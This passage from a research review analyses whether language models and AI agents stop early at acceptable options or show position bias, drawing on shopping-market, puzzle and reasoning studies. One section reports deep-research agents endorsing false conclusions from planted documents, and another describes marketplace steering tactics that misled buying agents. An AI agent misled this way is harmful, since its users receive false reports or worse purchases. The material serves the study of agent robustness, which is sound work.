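A mechanism that can produce primacy may not have affected a particular choice. One reason is that these studies measure the size of influence but not its direction. In the list E-D-C-B-A, E comes first and is worth only 1. A large influence from E on the final state might make the model more likely to choose E, or might make it reject E more firmly. Chowdhury warns that influence does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work.

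The causal mask also pushes every model that has one in the same direction, so it alone cannot explain why models favour different positions. In the shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 preferred the first product in a text list and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third.

Suppose a model picks A when the options are listed as A-B-C-D-E and B when they are listed as B-A-C-D-E. The causal attention mask could have given the first option more influence, or the model could have learned in training that first answers are often correct. It could also have learned to mark each option as acceptable or not and report the first acceptable one. All three explanations involve the same layers and position encodings, so we cannot tell which is right by showing that these parts can favour early options.

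Changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the choices change gives stronger evidence, but it may still not separate the explanations. Laya's alternative layout removes nearly all the information about which option came first. Without that information, a model can neither give the first option a bonus nor report the first acceptable one, so we would expect the flip rate to fall under either explanation, as it did, to 0.5%.

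## Can a model that reads the whole list still stop early in effect?

A language model with the whole list in its prompt cannot literally stop early, because it processes every option before it starts to answer. It therefore saves none of the effort that Simon's rule saves by leaving options unexamined.

A model that reads the whole list can still stop early in effect, so its order effects may not all be position bias. It can process an option without comparing it with the others. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and can consider the options one at a time as they do.

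A model that reads the whole list stops early in effect if nothing listed after the first acceptable option changes its choice. For example, if the order is B-A-C-D-E and B meets the aspiration level of 6, the model answers B whether A is worth 9 or 900. An experimenter can test this even though the model has processed every option, because the claim is about which options affect the choice.

Some writers use "satisficing" more loosely. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) compares position bias in models to order effects among survey respondents who skip or rush through understanding a question and judging the answers. In this sense, a model could satisfice by treating every option superficially. Almost any order effect would then count as satisficing, which would make satisficing hard to distinguish from position bias.

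### Marking options without comparing them

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-70B finds the items in a list that meet a criterion, such as being a fruit. When the question came after the list, the model relied on a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. At the end of the prompt, these "filter heads" represented the criterion and attended to the items that met it.

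The researchers copied this representation from a prompt that asked for one category into a prompt that asked for another. In 86% of cases, the model then picked the item that met the copied criterion. Disabling the 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions the model had answered correctly. Disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

When the question came before the list, copying the representation had almost no effect. The model seemed to check each item as it read it and store the result with the item as a flag. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues altered the stored states so that only a wrong item carried the flag. The model then consistently chose that item, provided they transferred the rest of the question's context at an early or middle layer.

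A model can check items against a criterion without ranking them. On a task that asked for the first match in a list, disabling filter heads cut accuracy to 13.1%. A transformer can therefore read a whole list, find the items that qualify and report the first, which would have the same effect as stopping early.

Sen Sharma and colleagues told the model to report the first match, and most of their criteria were categories such as fruit or profession. Their results show that a model can pick the first match when told to, but not that it settles for the first acceptable option when a user asks for the best one.

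### Is the written reasoning a search?

A model that writes "B meets the requirement" and then answers B may have favoured B before it wrote anything, even though it seems to have searched the list and stopped there.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested this with three Qwen3 models. They cut off the written reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never differed from the one it gave with no reasoning. When the task was to select a software tool, the answer almost never changed. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after its last change.

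How early a model's final answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting that answer partway through the reasoning: interrupting the model and making it answer, applying probes (small classifiers trained on its internal activity), and having another language model read the text so far. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the first two methods predicted the final answer long before reading the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For GPT-OSS 120B, reading the text still lagged behind the other two methods on GPQA-Diamond, though by less than on MMLU.

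Probes can mislead, however. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B on a reasoning task with several candidate answers, just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A probe may therefore detect the candidate the model is about to mention rather than a settled choice. This doesn't always happen. In a different model on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. The problem also does not affect interrupted answers, which come from the model itself.

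Interrupting a model shows what it would answer if it had to stop writing, but that answer may be only a provisional favourite that later reasoning confirms. Even so, if the model had that favourite from the start, it did not find it through the written search, so the text is weak evidence about the order in which the model considered the options.

Writing out reasoning can nonetheless change position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for reasoning raised the estimated bias in three of four small models. The estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B and reversed direction in Qwen 3 8B, from 0.305 to −1.141. The paper suggests that the reasoning either depended on where it started or rationalised an existing bias. But *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions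 when they answered questions using several documents.

The type of question may explain the disagreement. A question about a document has a right answer, and more reasoning can help a model find it. When a choice depends on taste for risk, more than one option is defensible, so a model that starts by writing about one option has less reason to switch. But the two studies also used different models, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

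### Choosing among 160 candidates

If later options are less likely to change a model's choice, the effect should be easier to see in a long list. *Overwhelmed by Choice*, cited earlier for the drift towards early positions, used lists of 5 to 160 candidates with exactly one correct answer. The tasks included matching a passage to a question (HotpotQA) and making a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC).

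Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The next table gives the results for 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% |

The stronger GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on MIMIC with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

A longer list also makes the prompt longer, which might cause the decline. To test this, the researchers kept the candidates the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, this slightly improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini and barely affected Qwen3-30B. On MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 8.5 percentage points. This control is incomplete because 155 extra HotpotQA passages would add more text, roughly 14,000 tokens. However, making the wrong answers longer also did not consistently reproduce the decline. Prompt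 length probably explains some of the loss on MIMIC, but not most of the decline.

With 160 candidates, the bias towards early positions was strong. On MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B made 46%. The candidates were numbered, so the models might have been responding to low numbers rather than early positions. But when the researchers reversed the numbering, the bias towards early positions remained.

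### Why attention does not explain these choices

On HotpotQA lists of 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose mostly from the front. Greater attention to early candidates doesn't seem to explain this, because Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates. If choices simply followed attention, Phi-4-mini should have favoured the end of the list.

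This does not refute the theories of attention in the previous section, which trace how information from each token builds up over many layers. A candidate that receives little attention in the late layers can still have shaped the states of the tokens after it. We also cannot tell from the attention pattern whether the model stopped early in effect, because it might attend to a late candidate in order to reject it, or attend to every candidate and report the first acceptable one.

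### A fading influence is not a stopping rule

The result closest to early stopping in *Overwhelmed by Choice* comes from an experiment that varied the position of the correct answer. The researchers first left the correct answer out of the list and recorded which wrong answer the model scored highest. They then inserted it at different places, keeping the wrong answers the same. The later it appeared, the more often Llama-3.1-8B still scored the same wrong answer highest. The probability the model gave the correct answer also fell, though in some stronger models it recovered slightly when the correct answer was near the very end.

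A satisficer would also ignore a correct answer that came after an acceptable one, but its rule depends on the options' values, whereas a fading influence depends on their positions. We can compare a satisficer whose aspiration level is 6 with a chooser that reads all five options from the earlier example and multiplies their values by 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 from top to bottom.

| List | Chooser with fading weights | Satisficer |
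|---|---|---|
| B-A-C-D-E | A (8.1 against 7 for B) | B |
| B-C-D-E-A | B (7 against 5.4 for A) | B |
| B-C-D-E-A, with A worth 12 | A (7.2 against 7 for B) | B |

Moving A down the list changes the first chooser's answer, but that chooser still picks A from last place if A is sufficiently good. The satisficer takes B in every case, because B comes first and is good enough.

The average results can't separate these two choosers. If the model's original favourite is also the first acceptable answer, a satisficer picks the correct answer when it comes before the favourite and ignores it when it comes after, so its choices on a single question change abruptly at the favourite's position. But that position varies between questions, so the average can decline smoothly, much as pooling students with different standards could smooth the stopping curve in the snack experiment. Measuring the correct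 answer's position relative to the favourite would be more informative, because a satisficer's choices should change abruptly once the correct answer comes after the favourite, while a fading influence should change them gradually.

Models may also simply be worse at telling candidates apart when there are many of them, which requires neither a stopping rule nor a preference for early places. As the list grew, the gap between the correct answer's score and the best wrong answer's shrank in every model tested, mainly because the correct answer's score fell. In Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, the average gap eventually became negative.

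### What regrouping and reordering reveal

*Overwhelmed by Choice* also tested two ways to restore accuracy. Regrouping splits the candidates into groups, has the model choose a winner from each and repeats until one remains. Reordering shuffles the whole list several times, has the model choose from each shuffled list and then has it choose among those picks. The paper reports gains of roughly 20 percentage points from both methods with 160 candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.0% with regrouping and to 76.5% with reordering.

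A satisficer with a fixed standard would not gain from either method. Suppose four candidates meet its standard, one of them is correct, and their positions are random. In a single pass, it picks the correct one a quarter of the time. Regrouping or reshuffling gives the correct candidate several chances to advance, but the other three get the same chances. In the last round the satisficer again takes the first acceptable candidate it reaches, so it still ends with the correct answer a quarter of the time.

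A genuine gain therefore suggests that the model compares candidates, and does this better when the list is short. The alternative explanation is that the model satisfices but raises its standard for short lists, though Caplin and colleagues found the opposite in people choosing among sums.

The gain from regrouping is better evidence for this than the gain from reordering. When the researchers repeated the reordering method with five random seeds, using the same model, dataset and number of candidates, it averaged 54.4% accuracy. That is below the 57.5% for a single pass and far below the 76.5% reported elsewhere in the paper, which does not reconcile the figures.

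### Puzzles in which the model builds its own options

A list of candidates gives the model every option before it begins to answer, whereas a puzzle prompt gives only the rules and the model has to construct each solution. It can therefore literally leave a solution unexamined, by never constructing it.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles with several valid solutions. In the main set, the models had to assign five entities to five values, subject to facts such as "E1 is not in V2" that left exactly two, four or six solutions. The prompt stated that any complete solution was acceptable. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

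The models tended to repeat the same answer. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent answer made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with about 26% if it had chosen at random. The models could find the other solutions, though. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it otherwise.

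Hou and Tang wanted to know whether a simple search would predict the favourite. Their search fills in one entity at a time, tries its values in prompt order, backs up when it gets stuck and stops at the first complete solution. Its result depends on which entity it fills in first.

A smaller puzzle illustrates this. Ann, Ben and Cal must each work one day, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and Cal can't work on Wednesday.

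| Whom the search fills in first | Steps | Rota it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | Ann takes Monday. If Ben takes Tuesday, no day is left for Cal, so Ben takes Wednesday and Cal takes Tuesday. | Ann Monday, Ben Wednesday, Cal Tuesday |
| Fewest possible days first | Cal takes Monday, Ann takes Tuesday and Ben takes Wednesday. | Ann Tuesday, Ben Wednesday, Cal Monday |

Both rotas are valid. A model's answer can therefore show which search its behaviour resembles.

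Hou and Tang used earlier data to choose the search that best fitted each model. They then wrote 48 new puzzles, showed each in four forms and fixed their predictions before collecting answers. Where the two searches predicted different solutions, 42% to 48% of the answers from the three main models matched the search that started with the fewest candidates, and 11% to 16% matched the search in name order. The difference was 26 to 37 percentage points in these models and 40 points in gpt-oss-120b.

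Fixing the predictions in advance matters because a researcher who chooses the inspection order afterwards can explain any answer, a problem already noted in the theory of satisficing. The best prediction still matched fewer than half of the answers. The test also cannot show that models count candidates, because the entity with the fewest candidates is also the one mentioned in the most facts. A model that started with the most-mentioned entity would give the same answers.

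### Two orders with unequal effects

Next, Hou and Tang separately varied the order in which the prompt introduced the values and the order in which it listed the values that each entity could not take. They replaced the labels V1 to V5 with arbitrary words so that the models could not rely on numerical order.

In the rota puzzle, the first change would be to introduce the days as Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday. The search that begins with Cal would then put Cal on Tuesday, Ann on Wednesday and Ben on Monday. If Cal were unavailable on several days, the second change would be to list those days in another order. That would not affect the search, because it has to respect all the restrictions whatever their order.

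The models followed this pattern. Reversing the order of the values shifted answers by 38 to 42 percentage points towards the solution predicted from the search, while reversing the order of the restrictions shifted them by only 4 to 7 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in ordinary language about people living in a row of houses, reversing the order of the values had an effect of 33 to 41 points.

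This is better evidence of search than a plain order effect is. If a model switches from A to B when we reorder a list, the cause could be early stopping or a preference for early positions. The ordered search more precisely predicts which order should matter, which should not, and which solution each change should favour. A general preference for early items in a passage does not predict that one reversal should have at least five times the effect of another.

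A narrower position bias could still explain part of the result. A model might prefer values that the prompt introduces early. It would have little reason to prefer the values listed in the restrictions, because those are values an entity can't take. But a model that gave early values to early entities should often have matched the search in name order, which predicted the answers poorly. To fit the results, the position bias would have to affect values and entities differently, and it would then look a lot like the search.

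### Telling the model how to search

Hou and Tang also told the models which order to use. Instructions that fixed the order of both the entities and the values shifted answers by 39 to 72 percentage points towards the solution that a search in that order would reach first. Fixing only the order of the entities shifted answers by 38 to 83 points, and fixing only that of the values by 13 to 31 points. On ZebraLogic, the full instructions shifted answers by 27 to 54 points.

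So experimenters can at least partly manipulate a model's inspection order, which is usually hidden. But the user also told the model to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. If the model stopped early because it was following that instruction, this is little evidence of what it does without instructions.

Asking the models to choose a valid solution uniformly at random barely changed how widely they spread their answers over the solutions, but shuffling the prompt changed it a lot. We would expect this from a model that reports the first solution it finds, because asking for randomness doesn't change the order. It could also mean that models are bad at choosing at random, and Hou and Tang cite earlier evidence for this.

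To see whether the written reasoning mattered, Hou and Tang had the models complete the answer immediately, within 48 tokens. The advantage of the fewest-candidates search over name order shrank by 49 to 98 percentage points in the three models for which they could estimate it. We would expect this if the models searched in writing. But the proportion of valid answers also fell by 57 to 86 points, and a model that can no longer solve the puzzle will not show a clear search pattern, whatever it was doing before. The comparison also used a different mix of puzzles.

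The written reasoning gives better evidence on timing. Hou and Tang cut the reasoning off at ten-percent intervals and had the model continue 16 times from each point. Typically, the share of continuations that reached the original answer didn't hit 90% until the model was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Agreement rose by 11 to 44 points around the first tentative assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". The reasoning therefore seems to have helped decide the answer in these puzzles, unlike in many of the multiple-choice questions that Datta and colleagues studied.

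### When every solution is equally good

None of this shows that the models were satisficing rather than maximising. Every valid solution was equally good, so a maximiser that found all six and broke ties by taking the earliest would give the same answers as a satisficer. When Hou and Tang asked the three main models to list every solution, the first one listed matched the fewest-candidates prediction 70% to 80% of the time. A model that wrote such a list and then reported the first entry would have searched the whole puzzle.

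Hou and Tang claim only that their search describes the models' outputs, not the computation that produced them. Their results support a specific inspection order, but they can't show whether the models would have passed up a better solution, because these puzzles didn't have one.

Puzzles whose solutions differ in quality would supply one. Suppose each rota in the earlier example has a score for how well it suits the staff, and the user asks for the rota with the highest score. The table shows when a search starting with Cal would find each rota under two orders of the days.

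| Ann, Ben, Cal | Score | Place in the search, Monday first | Place in the search, Wednesday first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Wednesday, Tuesday, Monday | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A maximiser reports the rota worth 9 in both orders, however it breaks ties. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 6 reports the rota worth 7 when Monday comes first. When Wednesday comes first, it rejects the rota worth 3 and reports the one worth 9. A model that reports the first valid rota regardless of its score gives the one worth 7 when Monday comes first and the one worth 3 when Wednesday does.

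The user has to ask for the best rota, because if any rota worth at least 6 were acceptable, a model that stopped at 7 would only be following instructions. The experimenter would also need to check that the model could find the better rota and score it correctly, perhaps by adding clues as Hou and Tang did. Otherwise, a model that searched to the end but missed the rota worth 9 would look like one that had settled for 7.

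## What happens when agents must look for the options themselves?

An agent that has to open pages, send queries or wait for offers can literally stop early, because options it doesn't find never enter its prompt. Its software can also log every action, so experimenters can see which options it inspected, in what order, and when it stopped searching. Researchers needed eye trackers or an unusual payment scheme to learn even part of this about people.

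Such a log allows two checks for satisficing:

- The agent should choose the last option it inspected, unless it inspected all of them.
- The better the option it has just found, the more likely it should be to stop.

The exception in the first check covers a satisficer that finds nothing acceptable and goes back to the best option. Researchers applied similar checks to the online book purchases described earlier.

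Suppose the options from the earlier example (A = 9, B = 7, C = 5, D = 3, E = 1) are on separate pages, in the order B-A-C-D-E. The next table compares a satisficer with an agent that always opens three pages and picks the best of those options, and an agent that opens every page but scores the first option 3 points too high.

| Agent | Pages it opens | Buys |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with an aspiration level of 6 | B | B |
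| Agent that always opens three pages | B, A, C | A |
| Full reader that overrates the first option | B, A, C, D, E | B |

The satisficer and the full reader both buy B, but the full reader's log shows that it kept searching after finding B. A satisficer willing to accept B would have stopped there. The agent with a three-page limit fails both checks, because A was not the last option it inspected and it would have stopped after three pages whatever they contained.

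An agent may return to an earlier page to buy, so experimenters should search the logs for the last option it opened for the first time. A page of search results may also show the names and prices of many products, so a product that the agent never opened may still have been in its prompt. An agent that stops because the expected gain from another search doesn't justify the effort, as in Weitzman's model, can pass both checks without satisficing.

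### A market run by agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents buy restaurant meals or contractors' services from other AI agents. A buyer can search for businesses, send them messages, fetch their replies and pay. Businesses reply with text or with a proposal that lists items and prices. The buyer has to fetch these replies, so it can pay for one proposal without waiting for the others.

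Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's utility was this value minus the price paid. The researchers told the buyers to maximise utility by finding the business that met all the requirements at the lowest price, so a buyer that settled for the first acceptable offer was not following its instructions. But they also told each buyer the average total price of the items, which it could have used to judge whether a price was good enough.

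One experiment varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The next table combines numbers from the text and charts of *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's post about the study. Welfare is the utility that customers gained from their purchases.

| Model | Messages per customer with 100 results | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | over 110 | 1,700 | 1,350 |
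| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 40 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10–15 | 1,800 | 600 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–10 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 5–10 | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The post's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which agrees with the 44% decline that Bansal and colleagues report.

Most of the models contacted only a small share of the businesses, which Microsoft interprets as a willingness to accept the first "good enough" options. The fall in welfare is weaker evidence of satisficing, because a satisficer that stopped at the first acceptable business in the results would not be harmed by extra results further down. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more businesses when it had more results, and its welfare still fell by about a fifth.

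Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals were poor, and that agents accepted early proposals too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Some of the loss therefore came from contacting the wrong businesses, before any offer arrived.

### The first proposal

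Bansal and colleagues measured position bias directly by listing three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third result in 57.1% of restaurant purchases and 66.7% of contractor purchases.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Microsoft gives these shares of purchases:

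| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues call this "first-proposal bias" and claim that it gives response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each model seems to have made only about 15 purchases, judging by the percentages in the table, which are all multiples of one-fifteenth. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from the third business once, and one more such purchase would have roughly halved its ratio of 13 to 1. GPT-4.1's ratio was only 4.5 to 1 when it bought contractors' services. But the preference itself is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent choosing at random among three proposals would take the first at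 least 12 times out of 15 in only about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 purchases.

The experiment also involved no trade-off between speed and quality. The three businesses were identical, so an agent lost nothing by taking the first proposal.

### Were other offers in hand?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer", and that those with a 100% rate never waited to compare alternatives. But a 100% rate could have several causes, depending on which proposals the agent had fetched when it paid.

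| Proposals in hand at payment | What choosing the first would mean |
|---|---|
| One, with other replies still to come | The agent stopped before it had seen every offer |
| One, because it contacted only one business | The agent narrowed its options before any offer arrived, so the first proposal was the only one |
| All three | The agent compared nothing, favoured the first place, or used arrival order to break a tie |

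Neither the paper nor the post reports how many proposals the agents had received before paying, so the results do not separate early stopping from position bias. The even spread across search places offers a small clue, because if an agent had contacted businesses one at a time from the top of the search results, the top business would usually have replied first and won. The stronger models therefore probably contacted several businesses at once, but they could then have fetched either one proposal or all three before paying.

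Even if a log showed that agents paid after receiving only one proposal, that would not show that they had a standard for accepting offers. When the businesses are identical, an agent that accepts anything makes the same purchases as one that accepts only good offers.

Another result from the study suggests that at least one model was more selective. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 came close to the highest possible welfare and beat a benchmark that chose at random among the businesses that met all the customer's requirements. If proposals arrive in random order, an agent that accepts the first one to meet the requirements should only match that benchmark. GPT-4.1 must therefore have compared prices or waited for a low one, perhaps using the average price as its standard.

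A rerun could settle the question with little effort, since the software is open source and each payment identifies the accepted proposal. Nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models. *PriceBench* (2026), which studies how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats the first-proposal effect as something a model must overcome before an experimenter can identify its preferences.

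### Inspection and choice

A listing near the bottom of a page can lose sales because the agent never inspects it, or because the agent inspects it but undervalues it. Allouah and colleagues could not distinguish these causes because their shopping agents saw all eight products at once.

The distinction matters because the two stages can produce the same purchases. Suppose an experimenter shuffles five options, two of them acceptable, and a satisficer opens them from the top. It inspects slot j only if both acceptable options are in slot j or below. With n options, of which k are acceptable, the probabilities are

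P(inspects slot j) = C(n − j + 1, k) / C(n, k)

P(chooses slot j, once inspected) = k / (n − j + 1).

The second formula holds because all k acceptable options are among the remaining n − j + 1 slots. The next table compares this satisficer with a biased agent that inspects every option but favours early slots, with the bias set so that it makes the same share of its purchases from each slot as the satisficer does.

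| Slot | Purchases by either agent | Satisficer inspects | Satisficer buys, once inspected | Biased agent inspects | Biased agent buys, once inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 67% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |

The satisficer is more likely to buy an option it inspects late than one it inspects early. It reaches a late slot only after rejecting everything above, so the acceptable options must be among the few that remain. The biased agent is more likely to buy the options it inspects early.

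Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, measured both stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less.

Unlike people, the agents inspected the middle listings least often. A satisficer that starts at the top and stops at the first acceptable listing should inspect the last listing least often, so satisficing could explain the agents' pattern only if they inspected listings in a different order. For example, they might have opened a few listings from each end.

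At the choice stage, Wadi and Ma found position effects mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. More effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. This penalty looks more like position bias than early stopping, because failure to inspect a listing cannot explain it at this stage, and a top-down satisficer would be steadily more likely to buy a listing the further down the list it appeared.

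### Stopping on page 1 of 88

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine simulated online marketplaces, including a general shop and a lodging site. Each request combined firm requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as wanting the lightest laptop, so the user was asking for the best product, not just an acceptable one. Exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference.

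Each marketplace had a plain version and a version that steered customers towards certain products. The steered version used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, favourable rankings, discount badges and charges that appeared late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of sessions in the plain version and 17.3% in the steered one. Agents could take up to 250 steps but never reached that limit, so they chose when to stop searching.

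The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, and the best product was never on the first page. GPT-5.6 Sol, using high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of plain sessions. In all 50 steered sessions, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

This is clear evidence of early stopping, because most of the products never entered the prompt. It is less clear that the agent was satisficing with a fixed standard. The marketplace chose which products to promote at random, so the first page should have had about as many acceptable products in either version. A satisficer that stopped there in the steered version should usually have stopped there in the plain version too. The badges and sponsored labels might have made ordinary products seem better. The steered version also added steps to reach other products, which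 would give an agent that weighs the effort of searching a reason to stop sooner.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same requests but changed which of two preferences came first, for example low weight or long battery life. Every search ended within three pages. In 86 of 100 sessions, the agent bought the inspected product that was best on the first preference, although the request treated the two as equally important. A satisficer would have taken the first acceptable product, but this agent seems to have stopped early and then maximised over the products it had seen, using only one of the user's two criteria.

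### A sponsored slot

Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results without changing the product itself.

| Place of the product | Sessions in which the agent visited it | Sessions in which the agent bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sponsored slot | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

The 15 extra visits cannot account for most of the purchases, because 33 purchases would remain even if every extra visit had led to one. A satisficer with a fixed standard also does not fit these results. If such an agent visited the product in its normal place and did not buy it, it should not buy it after the product is moved to a better place.

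The agents might have overrated the product because of its position or its "sponsored" label. Or they might have chosen the best product they had seen, but seen fewer good ones when the sponsored product came early. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would need to know how many of the 48 buyers had also inspected the best product. If most had, early stopping could not explain their choice.

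The agents could search more thoroughly when the software around them encouraged it. Li and colleagues gave agents an optional tool for explaining, before they bought anything, why their findings showed that they had searched enough. On the tasks with 88 pages, this tool alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the steered version from 0% to 66.7%. Adding a fixed written summary of the user's request raised it to 80%. Written advice to search broadly and check before buying raised the rate from 0% to only 13.3%, although in the general shop similar advice made sessions nearly as long as the tool and summary did.

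### Finding the best product and rejecting it

Some agents found the best product but bought another. Li and colleagues identified 23 sessions in which an agent ruled out the best product because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged an important fact. Most often it confused the list price with the price the customer would pay.

Misreading a value can look like settling if we see only the purchase. Suppose an agent opens all five pages in the earlier example and compares the options, but misreads A's value as 5 instead of 9 and buys B, which is worth 7. It chooses B because of the misreading, not because it stops early or because of B's place in the list.

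A log of page visits may not reveal that the agent misread an option. If the agent opens A, misreads its value, then opens B and buys it, the option it chose is the last one it inspected, which looks like satisficing. But an agent willing to accept B's 7 should already have accepted A's 9. The experimenter therefore needs to know what value the agent thought A had, which its notes or written reasoning might show.

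The 23 sessions came from 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version. In 13 of these combinations, the agent bought the best product on another attempt because it handled the same fact correctly. Repeating a task without changing the order can therefore expose this kind of error, since the agent will sometimes choose differently.

A shop can also cause such errors by revealing information late. In one test, the results page showed the price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the customer needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model using low reasoning effort, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 sessions, each time choosing the one whose full price appeared late.

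### When search rank hardly matters

A search result's rank had little effect on deep-research agents, which search over many steps and then write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed documents supporting a false conclusion among the agents' search results. They tested six combinations of agent software and language model on 100 research tasks and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

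| Place of the misleading documents | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Front of the results | 66.2% |
| Spread through the results | 65.5% |
| Back of the results | 64.5% |

No combination of software and model varied by more than 6 percentage points. If the agents had read from the top and stopped at the first plausible source, documents at the front should have misled them much more often than later ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on a document's relevance than on its rank.

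This does not show that shopping agents compare all their options. A buyer has to pick one product, but a research agent can use several sources in one report and has less reason to stop at the first good one. The searches also returned only ten results by default, far fewer than the 88 pages that GPT-5.6 Sol faced.

The timing of the misleading material mattered more than its rank. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the material arrived before the research began, and in 44.2% when it arrived while they were gathering evidence. The rate rose sharply when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Late arrival therefore increased a document's influence, whereas in *Magentic Marketplace* late proposals almost never won. The difference may be because a research agent has little chance to check a late document against other sources, while a buyer that has already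 paid has no use for a late proposal.

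## Which experiments separate early stopping from position bias?

An agent's log can show where it stopped searching. No such log exists when the whole list is in the prompt, so the experimenter has to find lists on which early stopping and position bias would lead to different answers. Shuffling alone may not produce such lists, because a position-biased chooser can match some of a satisficer's statistics exactly.

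### Choosers that imitate a satisficer

In the five-option example (A = 9, B = 7, C = 5, D = 3, E = 1, aspiration level 6), the satisficer takes the option in slot 1 in 40% of shuffled lists. Suppose another chooser takes slot 1 regardless of its value a quarter of the time and otherwise picks the best option. The best option is in slot 1 a fifth of the time, so this chooser also takes slot 1 in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of lists. Counting only first-slot choices therefore can't distinguish the two, but recording which options they choose can. Slot 1 holds C, D or E in three-fifths of lists, so the second chooser takes one of them 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of the time, while the satisficer never does because all three are below its aspiration level.

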